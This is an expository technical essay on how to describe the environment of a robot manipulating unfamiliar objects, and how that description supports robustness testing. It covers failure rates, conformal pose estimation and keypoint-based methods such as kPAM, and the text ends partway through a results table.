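# Describing the environment to a robot that handles unseen objects, and what the description lets us test

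## What a state is and what a robustness test needs from it

Robotic manipulation is the use of robots to grasp, move and alter objects. Factories have used manipulator arms since the 1970s, mostly to repeat one programmed trajectory, with each workpiece in a known place and a fence between the arm and the staff. A household robot, by contrast, works in a kitchen its builders never saw, among mugs, bottles and leftovers that nobody measured beforehand.

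Engineers who build such a robot need a description of the kitchen to write down what the robot should do and to check that it will do so safely in kitchens other than the one in the laboratory. A sufficient description is called a *state*. A state is easy to give for the robot's own body, but nobody has one for the kitchen, so researchers use a range of substitutes, each of which suits some purposes but not others.

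Control textbooks define a state as all the information needed at a given time to model a system from then on. In *State variables*, Warren Powell accepts this definition but complains that it doesn't specify which information is needed. His checklist requires the state to contain enough to compute the cost of acting, the decision and the next state. In one of his examples, a traveller crossing a network wants to keep the second-highest cost on the route as low as possible. The traveller's location is not enough for this problem, because the next cost matters only in comparison with the two highest so far, so the state must include those two numbers as well. If the traveller wanted the lowest total cost, the location would be enough. What counts as a state therefore depends on what one wants to compute, including when the state describes a kitchen.

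### Cleaning a kitchen as a control problem

Gao (2021), in *Representing Unstructured Environments for Robotic Manipulation*, an MIT doctoral thesis, starts from the job of cleaning up a kitchen and writes it in the standard form of optimal control. The task is to find the policy π that makes the sum of c(x, u) over all time steps as small as possible, subject to

x_next = f(x, u) and u = π(x).

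Here x is the state and u is the robot's action at one time step, for instance a velocity command to each joint. The policy π maps the state to an action. The cost c assigns a number to each pair of state and action, with higher numbers for worse results, and the dynamics f give the next state. All three functions take x as an input.

Gao splits the state into two parts, x = (x_robot, x_world), where x_robot holds the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. For a humanoid that only has to walk, these are a natural state, and many control techniques start from them. A manipulator has to change something outside itself, so it also needs x_world, the environment state. MIT (2025) makes the same point in its manipulation course slides, which describe both the robot's state and the environment's state as under control.

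We can't write the cost function c(x, u) or the dynamics f(x, u) until we define x_world, because both take its variables as inputs. A cost for "clean" has to fall when a dirty plate reaches the dishwasher, so x_world needs one variable for the plate's location and another for the dirt on it. The cost should rise sharply when a glass breaks, so x_world also needs a variable for whether the glass is whole. The dynamics need still more variables, because what a stack of bowls does when the gripper nudges it depends on the bowls' shapes and masses and the friction between them.

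Tedrake, who supervised the thesis, had raised this difficulty two years earlier. In *Robust Control with Perception in the Loop* (2019), he asked his audience what the cost function for hanging mugs on a rack could be, and offered "Images of mugs on the rack?" as one candidate. Some learned policies map camera images directly to actions, so they don't need an explicit x_world. But anyone who wants to state the goal or test the result still has to refer to things in the kitchen.

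This problem does not arise with a single known object. x_world is then the object's pose (its position and orientation), and the cost can be the difference between the current pose and the desired one. Real kitchens differ from this case in several ways at once.

### Why x_world resists definition

A pose locates a mug relative to a template of known shape, but even within this one category, Gao found it surprisingly hard to define parameters that would capture the shape of "all possible mugs". No smooth change of dimensions turns a mug with one handle into a mug with two, because the second handle adds a hole.

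The number of objects may also be unknown. In *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains*, Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez (2021) observe that their problem is in principle a partially observed Markov decision process, the standard model for acting on incomplete information. They add that it would be very hard to write it as one, because even the dimensionality of the state space is uncertain. Each rigid object adds six numbers to the state for its pose. If nobody knows whether a cupboard holds four objects or forty, then both the length of the vector x_world and the values in it are uncertain, and an equation such as x_next = f(x, u) assumes that the length is known.

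Nebel, Dornhege and Hertle (2013), in *How Much Does a Household Robot Need To Know*, faced this problem with a robot that had to tidy two rooms. It had a map with the doors and tables but did not know which movable objects existed, if any. Planning with an unbounded number of possible objects is undecidable, which means no algorithm can settle every such problem. They therefore had the robot add objects to its list as it detected them and replan each time. Before the robot has looked anywhere, the list is empty, so every object on it is trivially in its proper place and the planner reports the rooms as tidy. To prevent this, they had to require the robot to inspect every location at least once. They also accepted that the planner might declare a goal unreachable when a tool not yet on the list would have made it possible.

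Other quantities, such as weight, exist but do not show in a camera image. In a worked example by Kaelbling and colleagues, the goal is to have a heavy green can on the desk, where "heavy" means 400 grams or more. The robot lifts the only green can on its list, measures 100 grams, and has to search a part of the room it has not yet seen. The usual way to handle an unknown value, which Powell also describes, is to replace it with a belief, a probability distribution over its possible values. In the can example, the robot keeps a distribution over each object's type, pose, colour and weight, and adds an entry for each new object it finds.

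A belief of this sort can represent unknown values well and, because its list can grow, unknown numbers of things tolerably well, but the designer must still choose the variables. Kaelbling and colleagues chose theirs for rigid objects that rest on a stable face and belong to a fixed, finite set of types, so the list has no entry for an unfamiliar shape. The paper's typical goals, however, include boxes that are taped shut and things that are clean or empty, and each of these properties needs another variable.

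Food is harder to describe because it changes into other things while the robot works. The course notes *Defining Robotic Manipulation* (2023) mention chopped onion as a case where tracking every piece is impractical, since cutting turns one object with one pose into dozens of objects. Tedrake asked whether anyone could simulate napkins, ketchup and soba noodles. A noodle has no fixed shape for a pose to refer to, and ketchup does not stay in one piece.

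Huang (2026) treated the question as open in *Deep Perception for Manipulation*, a lecture for a University of Washington robotics course. Huang asked the students "What is an 'object' here?" and said that perception depends on the task, then presented several kinds of state as case studies. These included the full state of a simulator, keypoints (named points on or near an object) and latent states (the vectors in which a trained network summarises its observations).

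### From "all possible kitchens" to an input domain

A robustness test is meant to show how a robot would perform across many situations, most of which it will never meet in the laboratory. Tedrake asked, "How do I provide test coverage for every possible kitchen?" Gao distinguishes two goals that people express in such terms. One is that the robot be safe in all possible kitchens, and the other is that it be very unlikely to fail in a usual kitchen. To compute whether a robot meets either goal, a tester needs an *input domain*, the set of situations the test covers. The second goal also requires a *prior distribution*, which assigns probabilities to those situations.

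We can define both for the kitchen with one known mug. "All possible kitchens" is the set of all poses of a rigid body, called SE(3). "A usual kitchen" is a distribution on that set, for example one that gives equal weight to every pose within certain bounds. If someone replaces the mug with one of a different shape, the new kitchen is not in the set, so a test over SE(3) does not cover it.

Making the set larger is easy but does not solve the problem, because a useful input domain has to contain the mugs and exclude nearly everything else. A grid of small cubes, each full or empty, can describe any mug to any desired accuracy. But as Gao points out, real mugs occupy a tiny portion of the space of all such grids, and a grid filled at random will almost never look like an object. No one should expect a robot to handle such a grid, so its failure on one is uninformative.

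The state also has to include whatever might cause a failure, so a test can need a more detailed description than a planner does. The pattern printed on a mug doesn't affect where the mug should go, so a planner can ignore it. But an unusual pattern may cause errors in the neural network that locates the mug in the camera image. Gao therefore leaves texture out when planning the robot's motion but includes it when testing, along with factors that are easy to write as numbers, such as the camera's position.

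### Running and scoring the test

Besides the domain and the prior, the tester needs a way to run the system in a chosen situation and a way to score the result. Testers usually run it in simulation, since real trials are slow and failures in them are expensive; Gao reports two broken gripper fingers during development. The simulator must build the scene from its description and, if the robot uses cameras, render images of it.

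The score can be a simple pass/fail rule, but a *risk function* r(x) is more useful where one can define it. Its value grows as situation x comes closer to failure, so it separates near misses from comfortable successes and indicates where to look next. (Here x stands for the situation that the tester sets up, which may include the lighting and the camera position, and no longer for a state that changes from moment to moment.) For aircraft, the obvious choice is how close two of them come to each other. Corso, Moss and colleagues note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) that safety properties generally refer to the system and its environment together. "The car shall not hit a pedestrian" is about pedestrians as well as the car, and "the robot shall not break a glass" is about glasses as well as the robot. The missing x_world therefore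 affects both the choice of situations and the rule that decides whether the robot passed.

### Proof, failure search and failure rate

With these elements, a tester can try to answer three different questions, and much of the imprecise talk about "safe" robots comes from confusing them.

The most ambitious question is whether any failure exists. Let g(x) = 0 mean that the robot behaves incorrectly in situation x, and g(x) = 1 that it behaves correctly. A proof of safety shows that the set {x : g(x) = 0} is empty. It requires a mathematical model of the system's internals, but no prior distribution, because it covers every situation in the domain, however unlikely. Corso and colleagues report that such proofs are feasible for some small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. Gao expects a whole manipulator built around such a network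 to be even harder to verify.

*Failure search*, also called falsification, looks for situations x where r(x) is at or above some threshold. It can treat the robot as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs. A successful search finds a concrete failure that engineers can reproduce and add to the network's training data. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence than a proof, since there may be failures in situations it didn't try. Finding a failure also doesn't show how often it would occur. Some searches use a prior to look for the most likely failure, but *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that failure-search methods in general tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

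The *failure rate* is the probability that r(x) reaches the threshold when x comes from the prior distribution:

p_failure = P[r(x) ≥ threshold].

Corso and colleagues consider the failure probability important for acceptance and certification. Estimating it also produces failures, and *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that the same computation can therefore also serve the search for them. The obvious method is to draw situations at random and count the failures, but this is slow for a good robot. If the robot fails once in 10,000 attempts, collecting a hundred failures takes about a million runs. A thousand independent runs without a failure rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only failure rates above about 0.3%.

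A failure rate depends on both the robot and the prior. If a robot fails exactly when a mug lies on its side, its failure rate is 1% in a household where one mug in a hundred lies that way and 20% in a household where one in five does. A failure search would find the same sideways mugs in both homes, because the robot and the input domain are the same. To set the prior, someone has to decide what a usual kitchen is, from expert judgement or from data, and a failure rate quoted without that decision means very little. The decision also requires variables to assign probabilities to.

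In place of a full x_world, researchers use descriptions that can be sparse or dense. A *sparse* description reduces an object to a few quantities that matter for the task, such as the 3D positions of a mug's base and handle. A *dense* description gives a value to every pixel, point or small volume, which keeps details that a collision check or a test may need. Sparse descriptions have fewer numbers to estimate and transfer more easily between objects that differ only in ways that don't matter for the task.

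A *hand-crafted* representation uses variables that people choose and can name, while a *learned* representation uses variables that a neural network learns during training. Learned variables require little prior knowledge, but a tester who picks new values for them cannot be sure that those values describe a real object.

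## Joint positions and the pose of one known object

Engineers have a state description for the robot's own body and for a single rigid object of known shape, so a tester can prove some things and quantify others. The results still depend on assumptions that may not hold in a real kitchen.

### Why position and velocity are enough for the body

Most robot arms have a sensor at each joint, typically an encoder, that measures the joint's angle. Tedrake (2024), in *Robotic Manipulation*, describes these sensors as inexpensive, accurate and robust. Differentiating the readings, with some filtering, gives the joint's velocity. Differentiating again gives the acceleration, but this is usually too noisy for fast feedback control.

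The state can do without the acceleration, because position, velocity and motor torque together determine it. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, writes the motion of an arm as

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ = τ_g(q) + Bu.

Here q lists the joint positions, q̇ the velocities and q̈ the accelerations. The matrix M holds the arm's inertia, the C term contains the forces caused by the motion, τ_g is the torque from gravity and Bu is the torque from the motors. M always has an inverse, so we can solve the equation for q̈. The acceleration then gives the velocity and position a moment later, and repeating this step gives the future motion.

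The robot's state, x_robot = (q, q̇), includes the joint velocities q̇ as well as the joint positions q, because the positions alone don't determine how the arm will move next. An arm that hangs straight down may be at rest or swinging through that point at speed. For an arm with seven joints, the state is fourteen numbers.

Strictly, these fourteen numbers are the state of a model of the arm. Tedrake gives the example of two engineers modeling the same two-link arm, one with rigid links and the other with slightly flexible ones. The second model needs extra variables for the bending. Models also contain errors. Tedrake reports finding wrong link lengths in the files that describe commercial arms to simulators, and says the inertia and friction values are often not accurate at all.

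### A safety proof for a pendulum

Most robot arms behave like a number of pendula coupled together, as Tedrake points out, so a single pendulum is a fair place to see what a proof looks like. Take a rod of negligible mass, 1 m long, with a 1 kg weight at the end and some friction in the joint. Suppose that it must never swing over the top, perhaps because that would wind a cable around the joint. If θ is the angle from the lowest point and b ≥ 0 is the friction coefficient, the equation of motion is

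θ̈ = −9.81 sin θ − bθ̇.

The state is (θ, θ̇). The pendulum's energy in joules, kinetic plus potential, is a function of that state:

V = ½θ̇² + 9.81(1 − cos θ).

The course worksheet *Discussion 2 Lyapunov Stability* sets the same function as an exercise, with a general constant in place of 9.81. To see how V changes over time, differentiate it and substitute the equation of motion for θ̈:

dV/dt = θ̇θ̈ + 9.81 θ̇ sin θ = θ̇(−9.81 sin θ − bθ̇) + 9.81 θ̇ sin θ = −bθ̇².

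The two gravity terms cancel and the rest is never positive, so the energy can't rise. At the top, cos θ = −1 and the potential energy is 2 × 9.81 = 19.62 J, so a pendulum needs at least that much energy to get there. One that starts near the bottom with V below 19.62 J therefore never passes over the top.

For instance, if a push at the bottom gives the pendulum a speed of 6 radians per second, V is 18 J and the pendulum can climb to at most about 147°. At 6.5 radians per second, V is about 21.1 J and the proof no longer applies. Strong friction might still stop the pendulum before the top, but we can't tell from this argument.

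A function like V, which is lowest at the resting point and never increases as the system moves, is a *Lyapunov function*. It lets us draw a boundary in the space of states that no trajectory crosses outwards. The proof covers infinitely many starting states, and we don't need to simulate any of them or measure the friction. Because dV/dt is zero at every turning point of the swing, showing that the pendulum comes to rest takes a further argument.

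If a motor applies a torque u, dV/dt gains the term uθ̇, which is positive whenever the motor pushes in the direction of motion. The proof then has to include the rule the controller uses to choose u. A real arm always has such a rule. Tedrake notes that the joints of the Kuka iiwa, a common research arm, practically never experience zero torque, because its software compensates for gravity and its brakes lock when the controller is off.

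The proof also doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. If a glass stands in the pendulum's path at 30°, the state is still (θ, θ̇) and V is still below 19.62 J, so the proof holds even though the pendulum breaks the glass. To prove that the glass won't break, we would have to add its position to the variables and model what happens on contact. A certificate for x_robot alone can show only that the arm stays within its own limits.

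### Joint readings as input to a learned policy

The pendulum proof doesn't depend on where we put the zero of the angle. If we measure θ from the horizontal instead, we rewrite V to match and reach the same conclusion. A neural network trained on joint readings does depend on the zero, because it learned from particular numbers. If we move the zero after training, a situation that was in the training data can produce readings that weren't.

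Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, showed how large this effect can be. ("Proprioceptive" means concerning the robot's own body.) They trained policies to imitate human operators who had done the tasks by remote control. In one task, the robot had to put a pen into a pen holder, and the table was 80 cm high in all the training data. The policy, which took camera images and the pose of the robot's hand as input, succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at 80 cm, and in none of 30 at either 72 cm or 90 cm.

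They then manually shifted the hand's reported height to match the new table height, and the same setup succeeded in all 30 trials at each height. The images had evidently been good enough. Because the table never moved during training, the hand's height in the room also determined its height above the table. The policy had in effect been using x_robot to infer a fact about x_world, and that inference was wrong once the table moved.

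Removing the robot's state from the input raised average success across the real-world tasks from 0% to 85% when the table height changed, and from 6% to 64% when objects were moved horizontally. This required the policy to output movements relative to the hand's current pose, and the cameras to show everything relevant to the task. With absolute targets or joint angles, the policy failed every trial outside the training layout, even without the state input. The best camera setup was a pair of wide-angle cameras on the wrist. The resulting policies may need retraining when the background changes.

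In *When Absolute State Fails* (2026), Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues tried a less drastic option. Their robot works behind the shelves of a convenience store. It slides on two rails, one horizontal and one vertical, and has to pick up a fallen bottle and stand it upright. Human operators recorded 2,500 episodes, about 70 hours of data. The researchers then trained the same type of network three times and changed only how it received the two rail positions and expressed the commands to the rails:

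- as absolute values;
- relative to where the rails stood at the start of the episode;
- with no rail positions as input, and commands relative to the current position.

The values for the seven arm joints and the gripper stayed absolute throughout. The team tested each policy at shelf positions from the training data and at new positions with new types of bottle.

| Encoding of the rails | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
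|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% (test halted) |
| Relative to the start of the episode | 50% | 25% |
| No rail position | 20% | 20% |

The first row shows 0% because Alvarez and colleagues stopped the test and entered a score of zero when the robot made dangerous movements at the new positions. The number of trials was also small. The 5% is a single success, which implies twenty runs, and the gap between 25% and 20% at the new positions is about one run. The advantage of the relative encoding at familiar positions is much clearer, and it also shows in the partial scores, which averaged 3.30 out of 4 against 2.25 for the policy without rail positions.

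Discarding the rail positions hurt performance in this task. The positions show how far the robot has moved since the start, and subtracting the starting value keeps that information while removing the robot's location in the shop. The result may not carry over to every joint, because the team studied sliding joints, where subtraction gives the same displacement everywhere, and left rotating joints for later work.

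Joint readings can also carry information that a camera misses. *ACiT* (2026), which introduces a policy that gives joint readings priority over images, describes a failed grasp in which the gripper closes completely and the arm doesn't take the expected load. The image is misleading because the cube is still in view, only displaced. The policy backed off and tried again, while the baseline policies kept searching in place in the runs the researchers inspected.

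*Blind Dexterity* (2026) went further and had a humanoid handle a football, a skateboard and a suitcase without any camera. An estimator could recover an object's task-relevant state from the history of joint readings, with much smaller errors once the robot had touched the object in an informative way. Before contact, the joint readings contain no information about the object. The method also worked within families of objects chosen for each task, so we still need to say what x_world contains.

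### A kitchen with one known mug

If a kitchen is fixed except for one rigid mug of known shape and weight, then x_world is the mug's pose (R, t), a rotation R and a position t, as long as the mug stands still. If the mug slides or falls, x_world must also include its velocity, for the same reason as with the arm. A point Y on the mug's 3D model is at RY + t in the kitchen, so we can use R and t to check for collisions and to test goals such as "upright on the second shelf".

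A uniform prior needs a bounded part of SE(3) as its input domain, because no probability distribution can be uniform over an infinite volume. The position t could be limited to a box above the worktop, say 2 m long, 60 cm deep and 50 cm high. Rotations need no bound, but picking roll, pitch and yaw angles uniformly makes the samples bunch up around two directions. The usual method is therefore to draw a point uniformly from the unit sphere in four-dimensional space and convert it to a rotation.

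With these choices, the failure rate is the volume of the poses at which the robot fails divided by the volume of all poses in the domain. A mug that always stands upright can vary only in its place on the worktop and the direction of its handle. If the robot fails exactly when the handle points into a 36° sector towards the wall, its failure rate under a uniform prior is 10%.

A uniform prior over the whole box is well defined, but in most of those poses the mug hangs in mid-air or cuts through the worktop. The tester can instead have the simulator drop the mug from each sampled pose and use the pose in which it settles. The prior is then no longer uniform, but it includes only poses that could occur. Six numbers are also few enough to search quite thoroughly, since ten values for each give a million combinations, a large but manageable number of simulations.

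All this assumes the tester knows the mug's pose, as they do in a simulator. The robot has to estimate the pose from an image, and a controller that works with the true pose may knock the mug over if the estimate is off by 3 cm.

### From an image to a set of poses

*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) replaces the single estimate with a set of poses that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It uses *conformal prediction*, which measures a network's errors on labelled examples and widens the network's output accordingly. The method works with any trained network and makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. For a mug and a target of 90%, the procedure would run as follows.

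1. Someone marks several keypoints on the mug's 3D model, such as the top of the handle. A trained network receives an image and outputs a heatmap for each keypoint k, which gives every pixel a probability of being that keypoint. Call the most probable pixel q_k and its probability p_k.
2. The engineers collect n further images in which they know the true pixel y_k of each keypoint, and which they did not use in training. They give each image the score max_k p_k‖y_k − q_k‖, the largest error of any keypoint, weighted by the network's confidence. The score is high when the network is confident and wrong.
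3. They sort the scores. With 200 images and a target of 90%, they take the 20th largest as the threshold τ.
4. For a new image, they draw a disk of radius τ/p_k around each q_k. If τ is 2 pixels, a keypoint with p_k = 0.5 gets a radius of 4 pixels, and one with p_k = 0.1 gets 20.
5. They keep every pose (R, t) that would project all the keypoints into their disks. This is the pose set.

If the new image is of the same kind as the 200 calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks when all the scores are sorted. The probability that its score is no greater than τ is therefore at least 90%, and at most about 90.5% if there are no ties. When the score is no greater than τ, all the true keypoints lie in their disks. The true pose projects the keypoints to their true pixels, so it lies in the pose set with the same probability.

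"Of the same kind" means that the method assumes *exchangeability*, so the joint probability of the calibration images and the new one must not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but consecutive video frames usually don't, because each frame resembles the one before. Yang and Pavone tested their method on LineMOD Occlusion, a set of 1,214 images of eight objects on a table. They argued that the dataset meets the condition because its makers took at most one image from each of a set of evenly spaced angles.

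The pose sets contained the true pose in about 90% of these images when the target was 90%, and in about 60% when it was 60%. This check slightly favors the method because the 200 calibration images were among the 1,214 test images.

To give a robot something simpler than an irregular set of poses, Yang and Pavone also computed an average pose and an upper bound on its error. The bound was always correct when the set contained the true pose, but for some images it allowed a rotation error of 180°, which rules out no rotation. A controller that would succeed from every pose in the set will succeed at least 90% of the time, because the set contains the true pose that often. Such a controller is very hard to build if the set includes the mug upside down.

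The 90% is an average over images and over possible calibration sets. With one set of 200, the true coverage is typically within about two percentage points of the target. Coverage can vary more between kinds of image. It could be 98% for mugs in plain view and 60% for mugs behind a jar, and still average 90% if few enough images show a mug behind a jar. The guarantee also applies to each image separately, so it doesn't ensure 90% coverage for a whole run when a robot relies on twenty images in a row. For a miss rate of one in a thousand, the engineers would need at least 999 labelled images, because with fewer the method has to return every possible pose.

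### Tighter bounds and unfamiliar images

A single camera measures distance poorly, so errors in a mug's estimated position tend to stretch along the line of sight. Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, accounted for this by enclosing the pose set in an ellipsoid whose shape they optimised, where earlier methods used a sphere. Their bounds on position were smaller by orders of magnitude, and the fast version took 39 milliseconds per image, less than the keypoint detection. A robot could use such a bound by approaching along the uncertain direction with its gripper open.

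However, they calibrated each keypoint separately, which weakens the guarantee. If each of ten keypoints lies in its region with 90% probability, the chance that all ten do is about 35% if the errors are independent, and could be zero in the worst case. On LineMOD Occlusion, the regions contained 90.7% of the keypoints, but the pose set contained only 68.5% of the true poses. The ellipsoid contained 91.1%, because it is larger than the set it encloses. Shaikewitz and colleagues call this closeness to 90% a coincidence. Taking the maximum over keypoints, as Yang and Pavone did, avoids the problem. Symmetric objects remain difficult, so the researchers left a bowl out of one of their tests.

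Exchangeability is harder to ensure in practice than in a benchmark. Because labelled photographs are expensive and synthetic images are easy to render, engineers would like to calibrate on synthetic images and then use the robot in a real room. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured how this affects coverage for a known satellite. The real images showed a mock-up of the satellite in a laboratory, either in soft light or under a harsh lamp. When they applied Yang and Pavone's method with a target of 90%, coverage was 80.4% in soft light and 66.0% under the lamp. With a target of 70%, coverage fell to 10.4% and 1.5%, respectively.

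Some of these failures are easy to notice because no pose fits all the disks. But at the 90% target, 8.0% of the images in soft light and 18.1% of those under the lamp produced a normal-looking pose set that excluded the true pose, and a robot that trusted the guarantee would have acted on it.

Chenni and colleagues fixed most of this problem by using an image-translation network to make the synthetic calibration images look like the real ones. The translation changes light and texture but does not move the object, so the known poses remain valid. Coverage rose to about 93% in both kinds of light, and unnoticed failures dropped to about 3%. However, the disks became larger, and in two example images the typical radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

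The repaired coverage has been measured but is no longer guaranteed. It can fall short by as much as the difference between the score distributions for translated and real images, and measuring that difference requires labelled real images, which the engineers lacked to begin with. The translation network was also trained on unlabelled images from the same laboratory as the test, so coverage could drop again in a kitchen with lighting absent from those images.

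Every method here also needs the 3D coordinates of the object's keypoints before the first image arrives. Someone has to measure this particular mug, and the coordinates are wrong for a mug of another shape.

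## Keypoints for mugs and shoes the robot has not seen

For his kitchen project, Gao first planned to extend pose estimation from one known object to a category by using a single template, a 3D model of fixed shape, for all mugs or all shoes. He would fit the template to the camera data and read off the pose. He dropped this plan because too many objects did not match the template's shape.

### Why a pose does not carry over to another mug

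If an object's shape differs from the template's, there may be no correct way to align the two. In *kPAM*, Manuelli, Gao and colleagues (2019) tried to fit a model of a shoe to a camera's 3D measurements of a boot. One algorithm, which could move, turn and scale the shoe, gave two different alignments when they changed its random seed. Another, which could also bend the shoe, gave a third. All three look reasonable, but none matches the boot's shape. A robot would pick up and put down the boot differently depending on which alignment it used.

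Even a perfect pose estimate can lead to failure, because a target pose is specific to one shape. Suppose the centre of a reference mug's handle is 6 cm from the centre of the mug. The target pose for hanging the mug on a rack puts the mug's centre 6 cm from the peg, so that the handle is centred on the peg. In a copy of the mug at 70% scale, the handle's centre is only 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 cm from the mug's centre, so when the robot moves the copy exactly to the target pose, the handle's centre is 1.8 cm short of the peg. If the reference handle's opening is 2.5 cm wide, the copy's is 1.75 cm wide, so a peg more than about 0.9 cm off-centre misses it.

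When the reference mug stands upright on a table, its centre is 6 cm above the tabletop. The centre of a mug 20% larger must be 7.2 cm above the tabletop, so in the reference pose the larger mug's base would be 1.2 cm inside the table.

We could fix the table task by measuring positions from the mug's base, and the rack task by measuring them from the handle, but no single origin works for both. Also estimating the mug's overall size helps only if mugs are scaled copies of each other, and real mugs also differ in the size and position of their handles. Choosing a new origin for each task is already close to describing the mug by the points that matter for that task.

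### From an image to a placed mug

kPAM, short for "keypoint affordance-based manipulation", describes every member of a category by the same few named 3D points. For mugs these are the centre of the base, the centre of the top and the centre of the handle; for shoes there are six. A keypoint doesn't have to be on the surface or visible to the camera, but it has to be well defined on every object the robot might meet. The system works in four steps.

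1. **Segmentation.** A neural network marks which pixels of the image belong to each mug.
2. **Keypoint detection.** A second network looks at the cropped image of one mug. For each keypoint it outputs a heatmap over the pixels and a depth estimate at every pixel. Averages weighted by the heatmap give the keypoint's pixel position and depth, and the camera's calibration turns these into a 3D point in the room.
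3. **Optimisation.** A solver looks for a rigid transform T, a rotation plus a shift, that would bring the keypoints to where the task needs them.
4. **Grasping.** A planner uses the keypoints to decide where to look for a grip, such as the rim of a mug or the heel of a shoe, and the camera's depth measurements to find a good one there. If the object is rigid and doesn't slip, the robot can apply T to the object by applying it to the gripper.

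For the task "put the mug upright on the table", the solver needs only the base and the top. They define the mug's axis,

v = (p_top − p_bottom) / ‖p_top − p_bottom‖,

and the problem is to find the T in SE(3) that

minimises (1 − ⟨(0, 0, 1), rot(T) v⟩)²

subject to ‖T p_bottom − p_target‖ = 0.

rot(T) is the rotation part of T. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which equals 1 when the rotated axis points straight up. The constraint puts the centre of the base on the target point.

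Suppose a mug lies on its side on the table, with its base at (40, 10, 4) and its top at (50, 10, 4), in centimetres. Its axis is (1, 0, 0), so the dot product with the vertical is 0 and the cost is 1. If the target is (60, −20, 0), the solver finds a quarter turn and a shift that put the base on the target and the top at (60, −20, 10), which reduces the cost to 0. The same equations work for a mug 8 cm tall, whose top would end up at a height of 8 cm. A rigid transform has six degrees of freedom. The constraint fixes three and the cost fixes two, which leaves the mug free to rotate about its own axis, so the handle may point anywhere. If the handle's direction matters, the engineer adds a cost on the handle keypoint.

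Keypoints let us write one cost function for a whole category, which a pose could not provide. They also give a usable answer to Tedrake's question about what cost function to use for hanging mugs on a rack. The transformed handle keypoint, T p_handle, must lie on the peg, and two costs pull the top and base keypoints towards their usual places. For the 70% mug, the solver moves the mug 1.8 cm closer to the peg.

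Engineers can add other terms, such as an inequality that keeps every keypoint above the shelf. Target positions for three keypoints that are not on one line fix the full pose, so a pose target is a special case of this method. However, the inequality applies only to the keypoints, and the solver has no information about the rest of the mug. The engineers had to specify by hand an intermediate position 10 cm from the rack so that the mug would approach the peg without hitting it.

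### Labelling effort and hardware results

The keypoint network needs images with known keypoints, but labelling each image by hand would take far too long. Manuelli and colleagues instead had the robot film a motionless object from many angles with its wrist camera. The joint readings gave the camera's position for each image, so software could merge the images into one 3D reconstruction. A person marked the keypoints once on the reconstruction, which took a minute or two, and the software projected them into every image. Labelling 117 scenes, which covered 10 shoes and 21 mugs in total, took less than four hours and produced over 100,000 labelled images.

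They then tested the system on a real arm with shoes and mugs that were not in the training data.

| Task | Test objects | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe on a shoe rack | 20 | 100 | 98 |
| Mug on a shelf, starting upright | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Mug on a shelf, starting on its side | 19 | 38 | 36 |
| Regular mug on a rack, by the handle | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Small mug on a rack, by the handle | 5 | 20 | 10 |

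A shelf trial succeeded if the mug ended upright with its base within 5 cm of the target. Only 19 mugs were narrow enough for the gripper to grasp when they lay on their sides. The paper's text mentions five rack trials per mug, but its results table and photographs show 120 trials with 30 mugs, or four each.

Both shoe failures came from inaccurate keypoints. In most of the other shoe trials, the keypoints were accurate to about a centimetre, but the shoe shifted as the gripper closed on it, and the wrist camera could not image it again. On average, the heel ended up 1.1 cm from its target and the toe 4.3 cm.

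In one failure, the robot placed a small child's mug upside down. The camera viewed the mug from the side with its handle hidden, and the network misidentified the top as the base. The mug was also smaller than those in the training data, which were all of regular size. The small mugs used in the rack test, whose handles measured less than 2 cm in height or width, were also unlike anything in the training data. Placing them on the rack required a total accuracy of 1 to 1.5 cm, and half the attempts failed. The results for regular mugs therefore don't apply to all mugs.

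The 100 successes with regular mugs are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from 25 mugs with four trials each, and trials with the same mug are hardly independent. Independent trials would rule out failure rates above about 3% at the 95% confidence level. If we count mugs instead of trials, 25 successes out of 25 are compatible with the robot being unable to hang up to 11% of regular mugs, and even that assumes the 25 are a random sample.

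Because T is rigid, it preserves distances, so an error of 1 cm in the detected base misplaces the base by exactly 1 cm if the robot applies T perfectly. Errors of 1 cm at both ends of a 10 cm mug can tilt it by up to arcsin(2/10), or about 12°. For a mug 5 cm tall, the same errors can cause a tilt of up to about 24°. A bound on keypoint error therefore gives a bound on placement error without a 3D model of the mug.

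Engineers could try to get such a bound with conformal prediction, as Yang and Pavone did for known objects. But we learn little about a new mug from a thousand photographs of another, so the calibration images would have to show many different mugs. With one image per mug, bounding the miss rate at one in a thousand would take at least 999 mugs.

### Oriented keypoints for tasks with contact

Placing a mug requires moving it to the right position and letting go. Wiping a board or inserting a plug also requires controlling forces while the objects touch. *kPAM 2.0* (Gao and Tedrake, 2021) extends the method to such tasks by attaching a coordinate frame to each keypoint. For a peg, the keypoint is at the end that enters the hole, and one axis of the frame runs along the peg.

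The controller outputs a velocity or a force for this keypoint rather than for the robot's hand. Software converts the command into joint motions and converts the measured forces into forces at the keypoint, as if the peg had a sensor at its tip. The controller therefore works the same way for short and long pegs, wherever the gripper holds them.

Gao and Tedrake compared this with an open-loop policy, which carries out a fixed motion without feedback, and with a pose-based method. The pose-based method detected the same kind of keypoints, then fitted a template to the object. The table gives the number of failures.

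| Task | Oriented keypoints | Open loop | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard | 1 of 25 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 25 |
| Printed peg in hole | 12 of 45 | 19 of 20 | 25 of 45 |
| LEGO block | 2 of 25 | 7 of 20 | 9 of 25 |
| USB drive in port | 9 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

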